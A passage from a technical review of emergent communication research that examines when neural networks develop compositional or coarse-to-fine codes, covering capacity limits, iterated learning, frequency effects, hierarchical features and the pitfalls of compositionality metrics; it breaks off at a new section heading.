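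Training produces compositional codes far more often than a random draw would, so something about the networks, the channel or the task must favour them. The main candidates are limited capacity, the need for new learners to pick up the code, and tasks in which separate features matter.

### Limited capacity

The idea behind the first candidate is that networks will reuse symbols if a limit prevents them from using a separate label for every object. Limiting the number of possible messages does not have this effect, because every object needs its own message in either kind of code. A code with slots may even need more possible messages, since it leaves some unused. The limit has to apply to something else, such as the vocabulary or the networks' memory.

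Kottur and colleagues limited both. In their game, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, which vary in colour, shape and style, with four values each. A questioner has to find out two of the three attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, it asks a one-symbol question and gets a one-symbol answer. The networks learned to play almost perfectly on the training objects in every version of the game, but their codes differed.

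When both networks had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together to label the whole object. For example, the pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a filled red triangle. The networks succeeded with only 25.6% of unseen objects.

The researchers then allowed three question symbols, one for each attribute, and 12 answer symbols, one for each value. The networks did not develop a compositional code, even though these vocabulary sizes seem to favor one. The questioner used its first question to indicate which two attributes it wanted, and the answerer gave each of the 16 possible combinations of values an arbitrary pair of symbols, so the second answer could not be interpreted without the first.

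Finally, the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so its answer could not depend on whether a question came first or second. Each question symbol then came to stand for one attribute, and each answer had a fixed meaning for a given question: when the questioner asked for the colour, the answer 1 always meant blue.

Under these restrictions, only a compositional code can solve all three tasks perfectly. Two answers with four options each can distinguish exactly 16 cases, and colour and shape together have 16 combinations, so the answers cannot also depend on style. The same applies to the other two tasks. With only three questions available, each question must be used in two tasks, and its answer can depend only on the attribute that those tasks share. The experiment therefore shows that networks can find a compositional code when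 no other code works perfectly, but it is weaker evidence about which code they find when others would work too.

In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) also criticised the test, because Kottur and colleagues did not report how much results varied between runs and because they held out objects at random. A code with one symbol for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could pass that test by combining the two to describe a filled red triangle. Cogswell and colleagues instead held out every object with certain pairs of values and ran each experiment 16 times. The smallest vocabulary without memory again gave the best results, but removing the memory alone made little difference.

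Resnick and colleagues studied how the size of the networks affects the code. A code with a separate block for each attribute has fewer entries to store than an arbitrary one, so they expected networks below some size to fail, networks of intermediate size to find compositional codes, and very large networks to memorise arbitrary ones.

They tested this with the million inputs described earlier, for which a code with separate blocks needs 24 binary symbols and an arbitrary code needs 20. The networks had between about 72,000 and 1.5 million parameters. None succeeded with 20 symbols or fewer. Larger networks could succeed with fewer symbols than smaller ones, but with fewer than 24 they had to use a code without separate blocks. With 24 symbols, all but the smallest networks could learn a perfectly compositional code, as measured by residual entropy.

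The evidence for an upper limit is much weaker. In one run, a network with 971,400 parameters identified all the training inputs and none of the held-out ones, so it had memorised its code. But even the largest networks did not usually overfit. Resnick and colleagues suggest that memorising so many inputs may require still larger networks, or that their autoencoder may be biased towards compositional codes. If the second explanation is right, some networks tend to produce compositional codes by default, provided the messages are long enough.

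Other limits affect which symbols reach the receiver or which sequences the sender can use. Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, report that codes were more compositional when the channel erased or deleted symbols. A plausible reason is that losing a symbol removes only one attribute from a message with a slot for each attribute, but can make an arbitrary label useless. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* found that simulated constraints on pronunciation encouraged codes that join separate parts end to end.

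### Codes that new learners can pick up

In iterated learning, a method from research on human language, a learner sees the messages for only some of the inputs, works out messages for the rest, and then teaches the resulting code to the next learner.

Suppose a learner of Code 1 sees only four messages: aa for the red circle, ab for the red square, bc for the green triangle and ca for the blue circle. The two red objects share their first letter, so the first slot must give the colour. The four messages include every colour and every shape, so the learner can work out the other five. In Code 2, the messages for the same four objects don't show which of the remaining messages goes with which object. A learner that assigned the five unused messages at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting them all right.

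The learner's guesses then become part of the code it teaches. Messages that fit a pattern tend to pass unchanged from one learner to the next, while arbitrary messages keep changing. If a guess happens to extend a pattern, the next learner has more evidence for that pattern. Over generations, the code becomes more regular until learners can reproduce all of it from a sample.

The difference grows with the size of the grid. With two attributes of 100 values each, a learner that sees a random 1,000 of the 10,000 objects has about a 99.5% chance of seeing every value. If it does, it can reconstruct a code with one slot per attribute, but a learner of an arbitrary code would have to guess the other 9,000 messages.

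Which codes survive also depends on the learner. Code 3 could survive if learners recognised its rule, but Kharitonov and Baroni's networks got only 8% of new combinations right with a similar code. A code that uses the same message for everything is even easier to learn than Code 1. Iterated learning therefore needs a second pressure to keep messages distinct, such as a task the networks can solve only if the receiver can tell the inputs apart.

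*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) shows codes becoming compositional as each network teaches the next. Inputs and messages are both strings of 16 binary digits, so there are 65,536 of each. Each new network learns from 320 of its teacher's input-message pairs, less than half a percent of the code. It also trains as an autoencoder that turns inputs into messages and back, which discourages it from giving two inputs the same message. Averaged over 30 trials, the codes became fully compositional, unambiguous and stable within about 20 generations.

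Experiments with larger networks usually apply the pressure differently. According to *CtD*, Li and Bowling (2019) and Ren and colleagues were among the first to bring iterated learning to emergent communication, by resetting networks to random weights between rounds. When only the receiver is reset, the sender keeps its code but earns rewards sooner for messages that a new receiver can learn quickly. This shifts the code towards regularity even if the new receiver could eventually see every input.

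Cogswell and colleagues applied this idea to groups of five questioners and five answerers, which played in changing pairs. At regular intervals, the researchers replaced one questioner and one answerer with untrained networks, which had to learn the code by playing with the others. Accuracy on unseen pairs of values rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Groups with replacements also did better than groups that trained equally long without them. The results did not consistently depend on whether the replaced networks were the oldest, the least successful or chosen at random.

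On images, the gains have been smaller. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* presents CELEBI, a training method for the reconstruction game. One component, progressive decoding, makes the receiver rebuild the image after each symbol instead of after the whole message, so the sender benefits from making every symbol informative as soon as it arrives. In another component, a new sender learns from the old one by producing messages from which the old receiver must rebuild the same image, but it doesn't have to copy the old messages. The full method also rewards the new sender for making its messages differ from one another. The table gives the average topsim over ten runs.

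| Training method | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|
| No new senders | 0.244 | 0.133 |
| No new senders, progressive decoding | 0.270 | 0.137 |
| New senders copy the messages | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| New senders match the rebuilt images | 0.283 | 0.156 |
| Full CELEBI | 0.292 | 0.153 |

Copying messages, the standard form of iterated learning, hardly raised the scores. Matching the rebuilt images worked better, perhaps because it lets new senders change the code as long as the receiver can still rebuild the images from it. But even the best score on 3D Shapes is far below 1, which a code would score if it gave each of the six attributes its own position and left the other positions constant. The channel had enough capacity for such a code, with ten positions and 15 symbols.

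### Frequent and rare meanings

If regular codes survive because learners see too few examples to memorise an arbitrary code, expressions for common meanings should be able to stay irregular. English verbs fit this prediction. Learners hear "went" often enough to remember it, whereas rare verbs almost always form their past tense with "-ed".

Sevestre and Dupoux (2025), in *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, looked for the same pattern in a reconstruction game with a million objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. They made some values much more common than others using Zipf's law, under which the probability of the kth most common value is proportional to 1/k^α. They then compared objects with only the five most common values to objects with only the five rarest.

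Topsim was about 0.28 for the common objects and 0.38 for the rare ones. When all values were equally frequent, it was 0.28 to 0.29 for both groups. The gap therefore arose because messages for rare objects became more regular, while those for common objects stayed about the same. With a steeper distribution (α = 1.5), topsim reached 0.45 for rare objects, but accuracy on them fell to about 94%.

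The difference faded with longer training. In a version with three attributes of 100 values, accuracy on rare objects rose between rounds 250 and 1,200, but topsim fell in every group and the most common objects stood out less. Sevestre and Dupoux conclude that limited exposure produces the structure, and that frequency matters only because it determines how much exposure each object gets. This fits their results, but they did not examine the messages. A low topsim can also come from synonyms or varying word order, so we don't know whether any common object had its own irregular label, like "went" for the past tense of "go".

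They also trained a new receiver from scratch in every round. Without these resets, topsim was lower for both common and rare objects. Training also converged more slowly without resets, so they ran it for 750 rounds instead of 250. Some of the difference in topsim may come from the extra rounds, since longer training lowered topsim in their other experiment.

De Ponte and colleagues found a similar effect when the frequencies of whole inputs followed Zipf's law. The code still became almost fully compositional by about generation 30, but messages for the most common inputs took longer to become compositional. Learners saw those inputs so often that they could memorise the old labels.

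By contrast, no stable code developed when the researchers applied the skew to each binary digit separately. The most variable digit was 1 half the time, and the least variable was 1 only about once in 32 inputs. Learners almost never reproduced their teacher's exact messages, and compositionality stayed around 0.4. The most variable digits usually had a reliable symbol, but the others did not, probably because a network can do well by treating a digit that is nearly always 0 as always 0.

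Sevestre and Dupoux also made some input values rarer than others, yet their codes worked for nearly all objects. One likely reason is that they replaced only the receivers, so their sender could keep its symbol for a rare value throughout training. De Ponte and colleagues' code, in contrast, had to pass through a new sender in every generation. Limited exposure can make a code more regular, but learners who see a feature too rarely may never acquire a symbol for it.

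### Whether the task requires separate features

Structure in the inputs may not be enough to produce a compositional code if speakers have no reason to mention it. *Function shapes form* (Mankewitz and Hawkins, 2025) tested this with 150 pairs of people in each of three conditions. One person saw four abstract shapes and described one in a chat, and the other had to pick it out. Each pair played 64 turns with a set of 16 shapes.

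In two of the conditions, the 16 shapes combined four top parts with four bottom parts. These two conditions differed only in which shapes appeared together. In one, the four shapes on the screen combined two tops with two bottoms, so neither part alone identified the target. In the other, the four shapes on the screen had no parts in common, although the same parts reappeared on later turns. In the third condition, no two of the 16 shapes shared a part.

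Mankewitz and Hawkins classified a sample of descriptions from the last round. When the shapes on the screen shared parts, 89.7% of descriptions mentioned both parts of the target. When the shapes did not share parts, 69.2% mentioned only one part, as in "diamond bottom". The full sets of shapes had the same structure in both conditions, so the difference came from what people had to distinguish on each turn.

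This is good evidence that need affects whether people use compositional descriptions. It is weaker evidence about how a compositional code first arises, because the participants already shared English. Describing a shape by one of its parts also differs from giving it an arbitrary name, since a phrase like "diamond bottom" is still compositional and only leaves out information the listener does not need.

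Requiring the receiver to identify every attribute does not guarantee a compositional code. Chaabouni and colleagues' reconstruction game always required this, yet many successful codes had low compositionality scores.

*CtD* ("composition through decomposition") instead trains networks on tasks that require them to communicate one feature at a time. In the first step, the sender sees several targets that share a single concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and sends one symbol from a learned codebook. A label for the blue circle would not fit the blue square, so the useful message is "blue". In the second step, the sender combines symbols from the codebook to describe targets that share several concepts, such as blue triangles.

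The researchers tested combinations that had not appeared in the second step of training. The THING dataset has abstract objects with five attributes, and SHAPE has images of coloured shapes. The matching score comes from *Concept-Best-Matching*, which pairs each symbol with at most one concept.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Matching score | Bosdis | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THING, second step only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
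| THING, both steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| SHAPE, second step only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| SHAPE, both steps | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

Posdis stayed low because these messages are unordered collections of symbols. On THING, the networks also scored 1.00 when they went from single concepts to combinations without any training in the second step. The compositionality scores dropped almost to chance when the first step used only one target instead of several.

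These are some of the clearest compositional codes that networks have developed, but the experimenters supplied much of the structure. They chose targets that isolated each concept, gave the codebook exactly as many entries as there were concepts, and made each message as long as the description it had to convey. The networks had to learn which symbol to use for blue, but blue was already a separate concept in their training data. The experiment therefore shows that networks will combine symbols for concepts that have already been separated, but not whether they would separate those concepts without this help.

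### Chance, built-in slots and split views

Kaszyński's bouncing-ball experiment allows a closer look at the role of chance. Two senders each watch one ball on video and describe it with two symbols from a vocabulary of five, so that a receiver can compare the balls' elasticity and friction. The senders train with three receivers at once, and all three receivers restart from random weights every 40 passes through the data.

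Of the 80 runs, 43 ended with compositional codes and 37 with holistic ones, and the compositional codes did slightly better on held-out combinations. The holistic codes used their symbols about as evenly as the compositional ones, but each position carried information about both properties. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so chance affected which kind of code developed.

Training conditions changed the odds, however. In the table, a run counts as compositional if its posdis is above 0.4.

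| Set-up | Symbols per ball | Held-out accuracy | Compositional runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sender per ball, no receiver resets | 2 | 77.7% | 20% |
| One sender per ball | 2 | about 78% | 54% |
| One sender per ball, longer messages | 4 | 87.1% | 35% |
| Three senders per ball | 6 | 98.1% | 100% |
| Four senders per ball | 8 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Four senders per ball, random frames | 8 | 97.3% | 100% |

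Iterated learning, which trained with resets and several receivers, more than doubled the share of compositional codes but did not improve average accuracy on new combinations. It was not strictly necessary, since a fifth of the runs without it were compositional. Kaszyński nevertheless calls it necessary in these experiments, partly because no runs were compositional under an alternative method, which penalised the sender for using varied symbols and made the receiver answer after each one.

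To test whether the positions worked separately, Kaszyński froze one sender with a posdis of 0.75 and trained new receivers to judge whether ball A's elasticity value exceeded ball B's friction value. The receivers answered correctly for 93.8% of held-out cases. Kaszyński then replaced one position at a time with zeros.

| Position removed | Needed for the question? | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
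| Elasticity of ball A | yes | 14.7% |
| Friction of ball A | no | 0.4% |
| Elasticity of ball B | no | 2.9% |
| Friction of ball B | yes | 15.2% |

The receivers relied on the two relevant positions and mostly ignored the others. This is stronger evidence than posdis alone because it shows how the receivers used the symbols. But all the messages came from one sender that Kaszyński had chosen for its compositional code, so the result does not show how well the positions would separate in a typical run.

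The architecture also makes a compositional code unusually easy to find. The sender has a separate output layer for each position, with two positions for two properties and five symbols for five values. Its visual layers come from a network that had already learned to make the same two comparisons. The 37 holistic runs show that these advantages don't guarantee a compositional code. Kaszyński did not test senders that write one symbol after another, like those in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, so we don't know how often compositional codes would appear without a separate output layer for each position.

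All 80 runs with four senders per ball were compositional, with an average posdis of 0.999. Each sender saw only two of the eight video frames and contributed two symbols. Kaszyński argues that the structure came from having to compress partial views separately. He rules out longer messages as the cause because a single sender with four symbols usually developed a holistic code. But he incorrectly describes this control as having the same capacity as four senders. Four symbols allow 625 messages, while the eight symbols from four senders allow 390,625.

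Splitting the video could also separate the properties before the senders choose any symbols. Friction affects how the ball slides, and elasticity affects how it bounces, so a sender that sees only the slide gets little information about elasticity. Senders did just as well with random frames as with consecutive ones, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but each sender still saw only a quarter of the video. Kaszyński did not test four senders that each saw the whole video, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of partial views from the effects of more senders and more symbols.

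Using more senders did not always produce compositional codes, either. In a second simulation, in which two balls collided, only 13 of 20 runs with four senders were compositional when the senders used a larger image-recognition network. With real videos of falling objects, two of ten runs were compositional with one sender, three with two senders and nine with four. Accuracy on both properties together was 50.8%, 55.0% and 52.8%, respectively, so four senders produced the most compositional codes but not the highest accuracy.

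## Features arranged in a hierarchy

In a hierarchical dataset, the inputs are the leaves of a tree, and the branches above them are more general categories. Every poodle is a dog and no poodle is a bird, so these categories can't be combined freely, as colours and shapes can on a grid.

A hierarchy gives a sender choices that a grid doesn't. The sender can name the general category first and then refine it, or give every leaf its own label and ignore the categories. If the receiver sometimes needs only the category, the sender also has to show which details don't matter, either by leaving them out or by using a symbol that means "any".

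### Two codes for nine animals

Suppose a tree has three categories with three animals each, and messages again have two symbols from a, b and c. The two codes below use the same messages, in the same order, as Codes 1 and 2.

| Category | Animal | Coarse-to-fine code | Leaf-label code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | poodle | aa | aa |
| | beagle | ab | ab |
| | husky | ac | bc |
| Bird | robin | ba | ba |
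| | owl | bb | cc |
| | duck | bc | ca |
| Fish | trout | ca | cb |
| | pike | cb | bb |
| | tench | cc | ac |

In the coarse-to-fine code, the first letter gives the category, but the meaning of the second depends on the first, so b stands for a beagle after a and for an owl after b. Strictly requiring each symbol to stand for one feature would therefore rule out this code. Its dictionary is also longer, with three entries for the categories and three more within each category, 12 in all, while the leaf-label code needs only nine. But someone who knows only the three category entries can already tell dogs from birds.

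Mutual information can separate the two codes, but only if the researcher allows for the fact that the animal determines the category. Every symbol in both codes carries 1.58 bits about the animal. That total has two parts:

I(symbol; animal) = I(symbol; category) + I(symbol; animal | category).

The last term is what the symbol adds for someone who already knows the category.

| Code | Position 1: category | Position 1: animal within category | Position 2: category | Position 2: animal within category |
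|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Leaf-label | 0.44 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 1.14 |

The 0.44 bits are no more than we would expect by chance on such a small tree. Skipping this step and computing posdis with "category" and "animal" as the two attributes would rank the codes in the wrong order. The coarse-to-fine code would score 0.50, because its first position carries 1.58 bits about each attribute, and the leaf-label code would score 0.72.

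Turning the tree into a grid doesn't help, because topsim then depends on how we number the animals within each category. This numbering is arbitrary, since a robin and a poodle don't share a feature just because both come first in their lists. If we number the animals in the order of the table, the coarse-to-fine code gets a perfect topsim of 1. If we list the birds as owl, duck, robin and the fish as tench, trout, pike, the topsim of the same code falls to 0.

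A better input distance counts the steps up to the nearest shared category, which is one step for two dogs and two for a dog and a bird. The leaf-label code then scores −0.06 and the coarse-to-fine code 0.58, the highest score possible with any assignment of these nine messages. The score stays below 1 because edit distance gives both letters equal weight, so poodle (aa) is as close to robin (ba) as to beagle (ab). If messages with the same first letter count as closer than messages with different first letters, the coarse-to-fine code scores 1 and the leaf-label code −0.04. This distance assumes that the category comes first, but a code that put it last would be just as regular.

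A pure tree also has no combinations of features to hold out for testing. A network that has never seen a beagle can't infer the second letter of the beagle's message from other animals, although it could still get the first letter right. The natural way to test generalisation is therefore to check whether messages about unfamiliar animals identify their category.

### Describing sets instead of single objects

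Researchers can also build levels of generality from an ordinary grid by leaving attributes open. "Small blue circle" is a specific concept, "blue circle" is more general, and "circle" is more general still. With n attributes of k values each, there are (k + 1)ⁿ − 1 concepts, since each attribute can take one of its values or stay open, and at least one attribute must be fixed. The concepts form a hierarchy but not a tree, because "blue circle" falls under both "blue" and "circle".

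A sender that describes only single objects does not need words for the upper levels of the hierarchy. Mu and Goodman argue that games in which both networks see the same scene and communicate about one object in it are prone to overfitting, which produces successful but uninterpretable codes. They compared this kind of reference game with two others. In the set reference game, the sender describes several targets that share a concept, and the receiver sees the same objects. In the concept game, the two networks see different examples of the concept, so describing particular pictures helps little.

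The codes from the two set-based games were more systematic by several measures. One was the uncertainty about the message given the concept, which is low if the sender describes a concept the same way each time. Another was adjusted mutual information, which corrects the association between messages and concepts for chance. Both treat the message as a single unit, so a sender with one arbitrary label per concept would get a perfect score. They therefore show that describing sets made the codes more consistent. A compositional code needs consistency, but a holistic code can have it too. Evidence about the parts of a message has to come from topsim and the reconstruction method described earlier.

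The concept game was also harder to train. Networks often failed to learn it with a very small vocabulary on drawings of shapes, or with a very large one on pictures of birds.

### Symbols for what does not matter

Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2025), in *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, trained networks on concepts at some levels of generality and tested them on others. Ohmer and two other researchers had studied a related game in 2022, in which the context determined how specific a message had to be. The networks in that game learned to communicate at different levels and could describe new concepts. When attributes didn't matter, senders either left them out or indicated that they were irrelevant. The codes also reflected the compositional structure of the concepts, and the researchers concluded that having to refer to things at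 several levels encourages composition.

Which of these two strategies a code uses affects its score. Three colours, written a, b and c, and three shapes, written d, e and f, give 15 concepts. Both strategies produce a perfectly regular code for them. One omits open attributes, so a red circle is "ad", anything red is "a" and any circle is "d". The other writes x for each open attribute, so the same three concepts are "ad", "ax" and "xd".

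Either one can have the higher topsim, depending on how the distance between concepts is measured. The simplest measure treats "open" as one more value and counts the attributes that differ. Kobrock and colleagues instead followed Mu and Goodman in using the Hausdorff distance, which compares the sets of objects that two concepts cover. For every object in either set, it finds the nearest object in the other set, and the largest of these gaps is the distance between the concepts.

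| Code | Topsim, "open" as a value | Topsim, Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Omits open attributes | 0.84 | 1 |
| Marks open attributes with x | 1 | 0.84 |

The codes swap places because of pairs such as "red" and "circle". If "open" counts as a value, these concepts differ in both attributes. But their Hausdorff distance is 1, because changing one attribute can turn any red thing into a circle or make any circle red.

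### Generalising up and down the hierarchy

In Kobrock and colleagues' game, the sender sees ten targets that fit a concept and ten distractors. The receiver gets the message and a different set of 20 objects, and has to label each object as a target or a distractor. In the "to specific" condition, the researchers held out every concept that fixes all the attributes, and in the "to generic" condition, every concept that fixes only one. The table gives averages over five runs. Guessing would score 0.50.

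| Attributes × values | To specific: accuracy | To specific: new messages | To generic: accuracy | To generic: new messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 0.92 | 46% | 0.71 | 20% |
| 3 × 8 | 0.85 | 55% | 0.68 | 17% |
| 3 × 16 | 0.82 | 55% | 0.63 | 25% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.95 | 56% | 0.82 | 26% |
| 4 × 8 | 0.95 | 34% | 0.82 | 7% |
| 5 × 4 | 0.96 | 35% | 0.84 | 0% |

Networks did better when they moved from general concepts to specific ones than in the other direction, and their senders produced more messages not seen in training. Kobrock and colleagues conclude that these senders combined familiar symbols into new messages, while senders moving towards general concepts mostly reused whole messages.

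They explain how a message for "circle" could exist before the test required one. During training, a sender describing blue circles sometimes faces distractors that are neither blue nor circles, so naming the shape is enough. The resulting message doesn't specify colour, so it has the right meaning for "circle" in the test. Other reused messages must have been too specific, which would explain the lower accuracy.

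The evidence for composition in the "to specific" condition comes partly from the messages themselves, where researchers found symbols with established meanings in new combinations. This is better evidence than the number of new messages, since a sender can also produce new strings at random. However, the composition was incomplete. Three attributes with 16 values each give 4,096 fully specific concepts, but the senders used only about 940 distinct messages, or 0.23 per concept. Many objects therefore shared a message, and the receiver often succeeded because the distractors were different enough from the target.

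The topsim scores are weaker evidence than they seem. For messages about the held-out concepts, topsim rose above its training level in the "to specific" condition and fell almost to zero in the "to generic" condition, which Kobrock and colleagues interpret as a difference in strategy. But the most general concepts, which specify only one attribute, are all the same Hausdorff distance apart when the distance is calculated over all the objects they cover. For example, "red" is one step from both "green" and "circle". A rank correlation is undefined when the distances don't vary, and any variation in distances calculated from sampled objects would be due to chance. We should therefore expect a score near zero from any code. Fully specific concepts don't have this problem, because each covers a single kind of object and the distance between two of them is the number of attributes that differ.

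Reuse of messages at the top of the hierarchy is compatible with a compositional code, because a concept with one fixed attribute gives the sender nothing to combine. A sender with a separate word for every value would describe "circle" with one word, and the researchers would count that as a reused message if the word had already occurred alone in training.

How often the task requires fine distinctions also matters. *From partners to populations* (2021), a study of how people and simulated speakers settle on conventions, used objects arranged in a real three-level tree, with shape at the top, colour or texture below it, and fine differences in frequency or intensity at the bottom. In the "fine" condition, every context contained a distractor that differed from the target only at the lowest level. The simulated speakers reached a successful system faster when coarse distinctions were enough.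 The same manipulation would suit neural senders, because a sender that always has to make fine distinctions has little need for words for the upper levels.

### Deeper trees from other fields

The hierarchies in these games have only a few levels. Two models of synthetic data generate much deeper hierarchies with known structure, although their designers built them to study other questions. One model represents a taxonomy, in which a poodle is a kind of dog, and the other represents a part-whole hierarchy, in which eyes are part of a face.

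*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a part-whole hierarchy, to find out how many examples deep networks need. The model replaces a class label with a group of s high-level features, then replaces each of these with s features from the next level down, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row, which has s^L features. At every level, each feature has m groups that can replace it, called synonyms, which the model assigns at random before generating any data. No group belongs to two features, so the bottom row always determines everything above it.

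With eight classes, eight features per level, eight synonyms, groups of two and three levels, the model generates all 8⁸ possible rows, about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

n_c × m^L

examples for n_c classes, which is 4,096 here. Shallow networks need a number proportional to the size of the whole dataset. The deep networks succeeded by learning to ignore which synonym they had seen. The researchers tested this by swapping a group for one of its synonyms and measuring how much the network's internal vectors changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs.

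The same swap would make a good test of a learned code. If a sender names the class first and the details later, swapping synonyms at the lowest level should change only the later symbols. If the sender labels whole rows, the swap should change symbols anywhere in the message. The test doesn't require measuring distances between inputs or assuming which position carries which level.

Cagnetta and colleagues did not train senders or measure messages. The closest work with discrete symbols is *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), which labels this kind of data one level at a time. For each group of neighbouring symbols, its algorithm builds a vector describing the contexts where the group appears. Groups with the same parent, called synonyms, have the same context vector in theory, so clustering puts them together. The cluster's number then becomes their symbol at the next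 level up. The paper proves that this procedure can recover the hidden levels. But clustering chooses these labels and no receiver has to use them, so the proof doesn't show whether a sender and receiver would arrive at a similar code.

For taxonomies, Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, use clusters from percolation theory, the study of what happens when sites on a lattice fill up at random. They build the hierarchy by joining neighbouring points in a cluster one link at a time, in random order. Each link merges two groups, and the merged group becomes a category above them. Every category gets a random value z, and the number that a network must predict for a point x is

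y = (z₀ + z₁ + … + z_d) / √(1 + d),

where z₀ to z_d are the values of all the categories that contain x, from the whole cluster down to x itself. The network gets only the coordinates of the point.

On a cluster of 200,000 points, a network explained 94% of the variance in y, as much as looking up the nearest known point did. Brill and Carlson then trained linear models, called probes, to predict the value of each category from the network's activations. The probes made smaller errors than linear models that used the raw coordinates, so the network had made the hidden tree easier to read. The improvement was smaller for categories that covered more of a cluster, perhaps because the positions of the points already reveal them. The probes did about equally well on every layer, so the layers didn't follow the tree from general to specific or from specific to general.

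A sender with such activations would have the information for a coarse-to-fine code, but it could not name every level in a short message. A point in a cluster of 200,000 has on average about √(π × 200,000 / 2), or 560, merges above it, according to a formula that Brill and Carlson cite, compared with about 18 levels in a balanced binary tree. The sender would have to choose which splits to report, so a researcher would have to measure information about each category separately instead of expecting one position per level. Brill and Carlson did not train senders, but their datasets store the true categories alongside the input vectors, so researchers could run this experiment with a sender that takes vectors as input. They leave a version with token inputs to future work.

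### Codes quantised in stages

Some autoencoders produce coarse-to-fine codes by design. In residual quantisation, the first symbol identifies the codebook entry closest to a vector, the second identifies the entry closest to the remainder, and so on. For example, a first codebook with 0, 5 and 10 represents the number 7.3 as 5, and a second with −2, 0 and 2 represents the remaining 2.3 as 2, for a total of 7. *HQ-VAE* (2024) describes repeated quantisation as refining a discrete representation from coarse to fine.

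The first symbol is coarse in the sense that it removes most of the error, but it doesn't necessarily encode the most general category. If photographs of animals differ more in their backgrounds than in their species, the first symbol may well encode the background.

*Hyperbolic Residual Quantization* (2025) tries to make the stages more like a real hierarchy by placing the vectors in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. The paper tests the method with supervision from the category tree of WordNet, a database of English words. It also tests whether the method can discover a hierarchy without supervision, using the codes to train a system that recommends products or films. The hyperbolic codes led to better recommendations than ordinary residual codes.

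Better recommendations are only indirect evidence about the hierarchy, because a code can help a recommender for reasons unrelated to categories. A more direct test would measure how much information each stage carries about each level of a known tree, as in the example with nine animals, and compare the result with the same measurement on scrambled codes.

According to *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2026), addition in hyperbolic space depends on how the terms are grouped, so the stages of a simple hyperbolic version don't add up consistently to the original vector. The paper corrects this but still finds that ordinary space is better for pure compression, while the hyperbolic version is most useful when the codes need a hierarchical organisation. Training a network only to rebuild its input may therefore not favour the more hierarchical code.

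## Whether the code carries the features the experimenter named

For both grids and trees, the researcher chooses the features in advance, and the scores compare messages with those features. A low score can therefore mean either that the code is holistic or that it is compositional over features the researcher did not list, as with the artificial Code 3. Networks that learn from images can develop more natural features of their own.

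Suppose a researcher draws three shapes in three colours and randomly varies two nuisance features, lighting and size. The sender's first symbol gives the object's brightness, and its second gives the area the object covers. On a simple scale, blue counts as 0, red as 1 and yellow as 2, and dim, medium and strong light add 0, 1 and 2, so the first symbol gives a total from 0 to 4. The second symbol combines shape and size in the same way.

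For brightness and area, this code has a posdis of 1 and a residual entropy of 0, both perfect. For colour and shape, the scores are 0.28 and 0.61, close to the 0.21 and 0.65 of the arbitrary Code 2. Comparing the code with scrambled versions would show that the messages are related to colour and shape, but not how.

The researcher can also make the opposite mistake. If they draw every object in the same light and at the same size, brightness depends only on colour and area only on shape. Posdis for colour and shape is then 1, and the researcher would write "yellow" in the dictionary next to a symbol that means "bright". The error would show only in new lighting, where a red object in strong light gets the same symbol as a yellow one in medium light.

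### What networks pick out of images

Attribute vectors hide this problem because they give the sender the researcher's features, already separated. In the survey by Bailey and colleagues, 18 of the main studies used only attribute vectors, and 11 used only images or other raw inputs.

Lazaridou and colleagues tried both attribute vectors and images. Topsim was higher with the vectors, and they concluded that structured codes are most likely when networks perceive the world as structured. The comparison is loose because the two games also differed in other ways. The attribute-vector game used 463 everyday concepts and five candidates, while the image game used 40 combinations of colour and shape and either two or 20 candidates.

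The four versions of their image game are more informative.

| Version of the game | Distinct messages | Training accuracy | What the messages conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 1,068 | 93.7% | Mainly location, with horizontal position first and vertical position last |
| 2 candidates | 13 | 93.2% | None of the listed attributes clearly |
| 2 candidates, object in a different place for each network | 8 | 86.0% | Mainly colour |
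| The same, with colours and shapes balanced | 5 | 90.4% | Colour |

Small changes to the game altered which features the code carried. In the second version, topsim was only 0.006, yet the receiver chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 13 messages must have carried some information about the pictures, but the researchers' chosen features (object colour, shape, location and floor colour) did not capture it well.

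The choice of distractors had a similar effect in the game with attribute vectors. With random distractors and messages of up to five symbols, concepts that shared a message had a median similarity of 0.43. When the distractors were things that often appear with the target, such as sheep and cows for a goat, the median fell to 0.17. The sender had to tell similar things apart, so it could no longer group them under one message.

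Lazaridou and colleagues also trained probes to read features from the sender's visual layers. In the last version of the image game, the probes identified location 89% of the time, colour 82% and shape 47%, although the messages conveyed only colour. The sender therefore had information about location that it did not send. The researchers suggest that it could not describe shape because it had not separated shape from the other features. But only the game's reward trained these visual layers, and colour was usually enough to win, so training also did little to make the sender learn shape. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) examines the link between visual features and messages by varying how networks process images and comparing the codes they develop.

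### Communicating about noise

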